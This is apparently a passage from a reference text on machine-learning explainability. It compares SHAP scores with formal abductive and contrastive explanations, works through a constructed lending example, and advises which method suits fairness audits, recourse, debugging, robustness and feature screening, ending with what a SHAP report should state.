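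Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing whether a feature matters near an instance by changing the feature many times and observing the model's output. If the output cannot change too abruptly, the user can calculate how many trials are enough. In their example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the user wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when the pixels change by 5%. About 20,000 evaluations detect such a dependence more than 90% of the time and never report one that does not exist. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five evaluations. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

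### What a guarantee costs

Formal explanations answer their question exactly, but they can be slow to compute, long, or dominated by a case that never arises. *Explainability is Not a Game* itself names computational complexity as a drawback. Even for the small digit-recognition networks described earlier, a single explanation could take an hour to find and could include hundreds of pixels. When a prediction has dozens of explanations, a reader who sees only one will not know what the others contain.

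A model constructed for this reference illustrates the effect of rare cases. A lender refuses everyone without a steady income. It approves everyone with one, unless they answer "yes" to all 20 other questions. The applicant has a steady income and answered "yes" to 19 of the questions and "no" to one. Fixing the income alone preserves the approval in all but about one in a million combinations of answers. An abductive explanation must guarantee the approval, so the only one contains both the income and the single "no".

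The corrected SHAP scores are 1/2 each for the income and the "no" answer. The ordinary scores, which treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely, are 0.50 for the income and 0.05 for the "no". If someone could really answer "yes" to all 20 questions, the formal result is a useful warning, because changing one answer would turn this approval into a refusal. If two of the questions contradict each other, nobody could answer "yes" to all 20, and the corrected scores give half of the credit to an answer that could never have affected the decision.

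One can exclude impossible combinations of feature values when they are known, or accept a set of features that keeps the prediction with high probability. Excluding combinations requires someone to specify what is possible, and it can make unused features relevant. Accepting a high-probability set can bring back non-zero scores for irrelevant features. Using a sample of real data avoids both problems but loses the guarantee about the model.

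### Choosing a method

Bordt and colleagues advise auditing fairness with fairness measures, since these already formalise what the auditor wants to know. A low SHAP score for ethnicity or sex does not show that a model is fair, because the feature's positive and negative contributions may have cancelled out, another feature may carry the same information, or the developer may have built the model to produce misleading scores. To check whether a particular decision depended on a protected attribute, an auditor can use a contrastive explanation, which can show that changing that attribute alone would have altered the decision.

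Contrastive or counterfactual explanations are the natural tool for recourse, when a person wants a different decision. The explanation should include only changes the person can make, and it should give the features' new values as well as their names. Showing several options is better than showing one, because the smallest change may be the hardest to make. SHAP scores can help narrow the search when the reference points are similar people who got the other decision, but someone still has to run the changed input through the model to check whether the decision changes.

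SHAP fits debugging best, because a wrong lead does little harm there. If a hospital's logo on an X-ray gets a large score, the developer has good reason to alter the logo and see whether the prediction changes. A small score gives little justification for ending the investigation. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley-based methods might inform such investigations, but doubt that they directly show whether a model relies on a spurious pattern or contains a data error.

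SHAP scores don't establish whether a prediction is robust, so testing robustness requires an adversarial search or a robustness checker, with a distance that reflects the threat. Finding an adversarial example proves that the prediction is fragile, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence of robustness. A checker that runs to completion can show that no such example exists within the chosen distance.

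Feature screening, where a developer decides which features to drop, depends on how each feature affects the whole model's accuracy. The developer can measure this directly by retraining without the feature and comparing the errors. The formal criterion is useful for showing that a trained model ignores a feature, which is true exactly when the feature is irrelevant to every possible instance, not just to one instance or a sample. If the model does use the feature, some pair of inputs that differ only in that feature get different predictions, and the feature is then a contrastive explanation for both.

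### What a SHAP report should state

Many of the misreadings above come from charts that show a number beside each feature and little else. A report should give the reader at least the following:

- The output explained: the predicted class, the probability of a named class, or some other number such as a total of points.
- The reference data: whose average the scores are measured against, and whether the calculation varied the features independently or kept their correlations.
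- The sign: which features pushed the output up and which pushed it down, and whether "up" means towards the prediction.
- The features included: which columns counted as separate players, since duplicates change the scores.
- The estimation error: how many samples the tool used, and how much the top places changed when it ran again.

For the applicant with a steady income and debts, the entry for debts could read: "Compared with an equal mix of all four applicant types, having debts lowered this applicant's approval output by 0.125 on average. It did not help secure the approval." The second sentence comes from the formal explanation and could not be inferred from any SHAP score.
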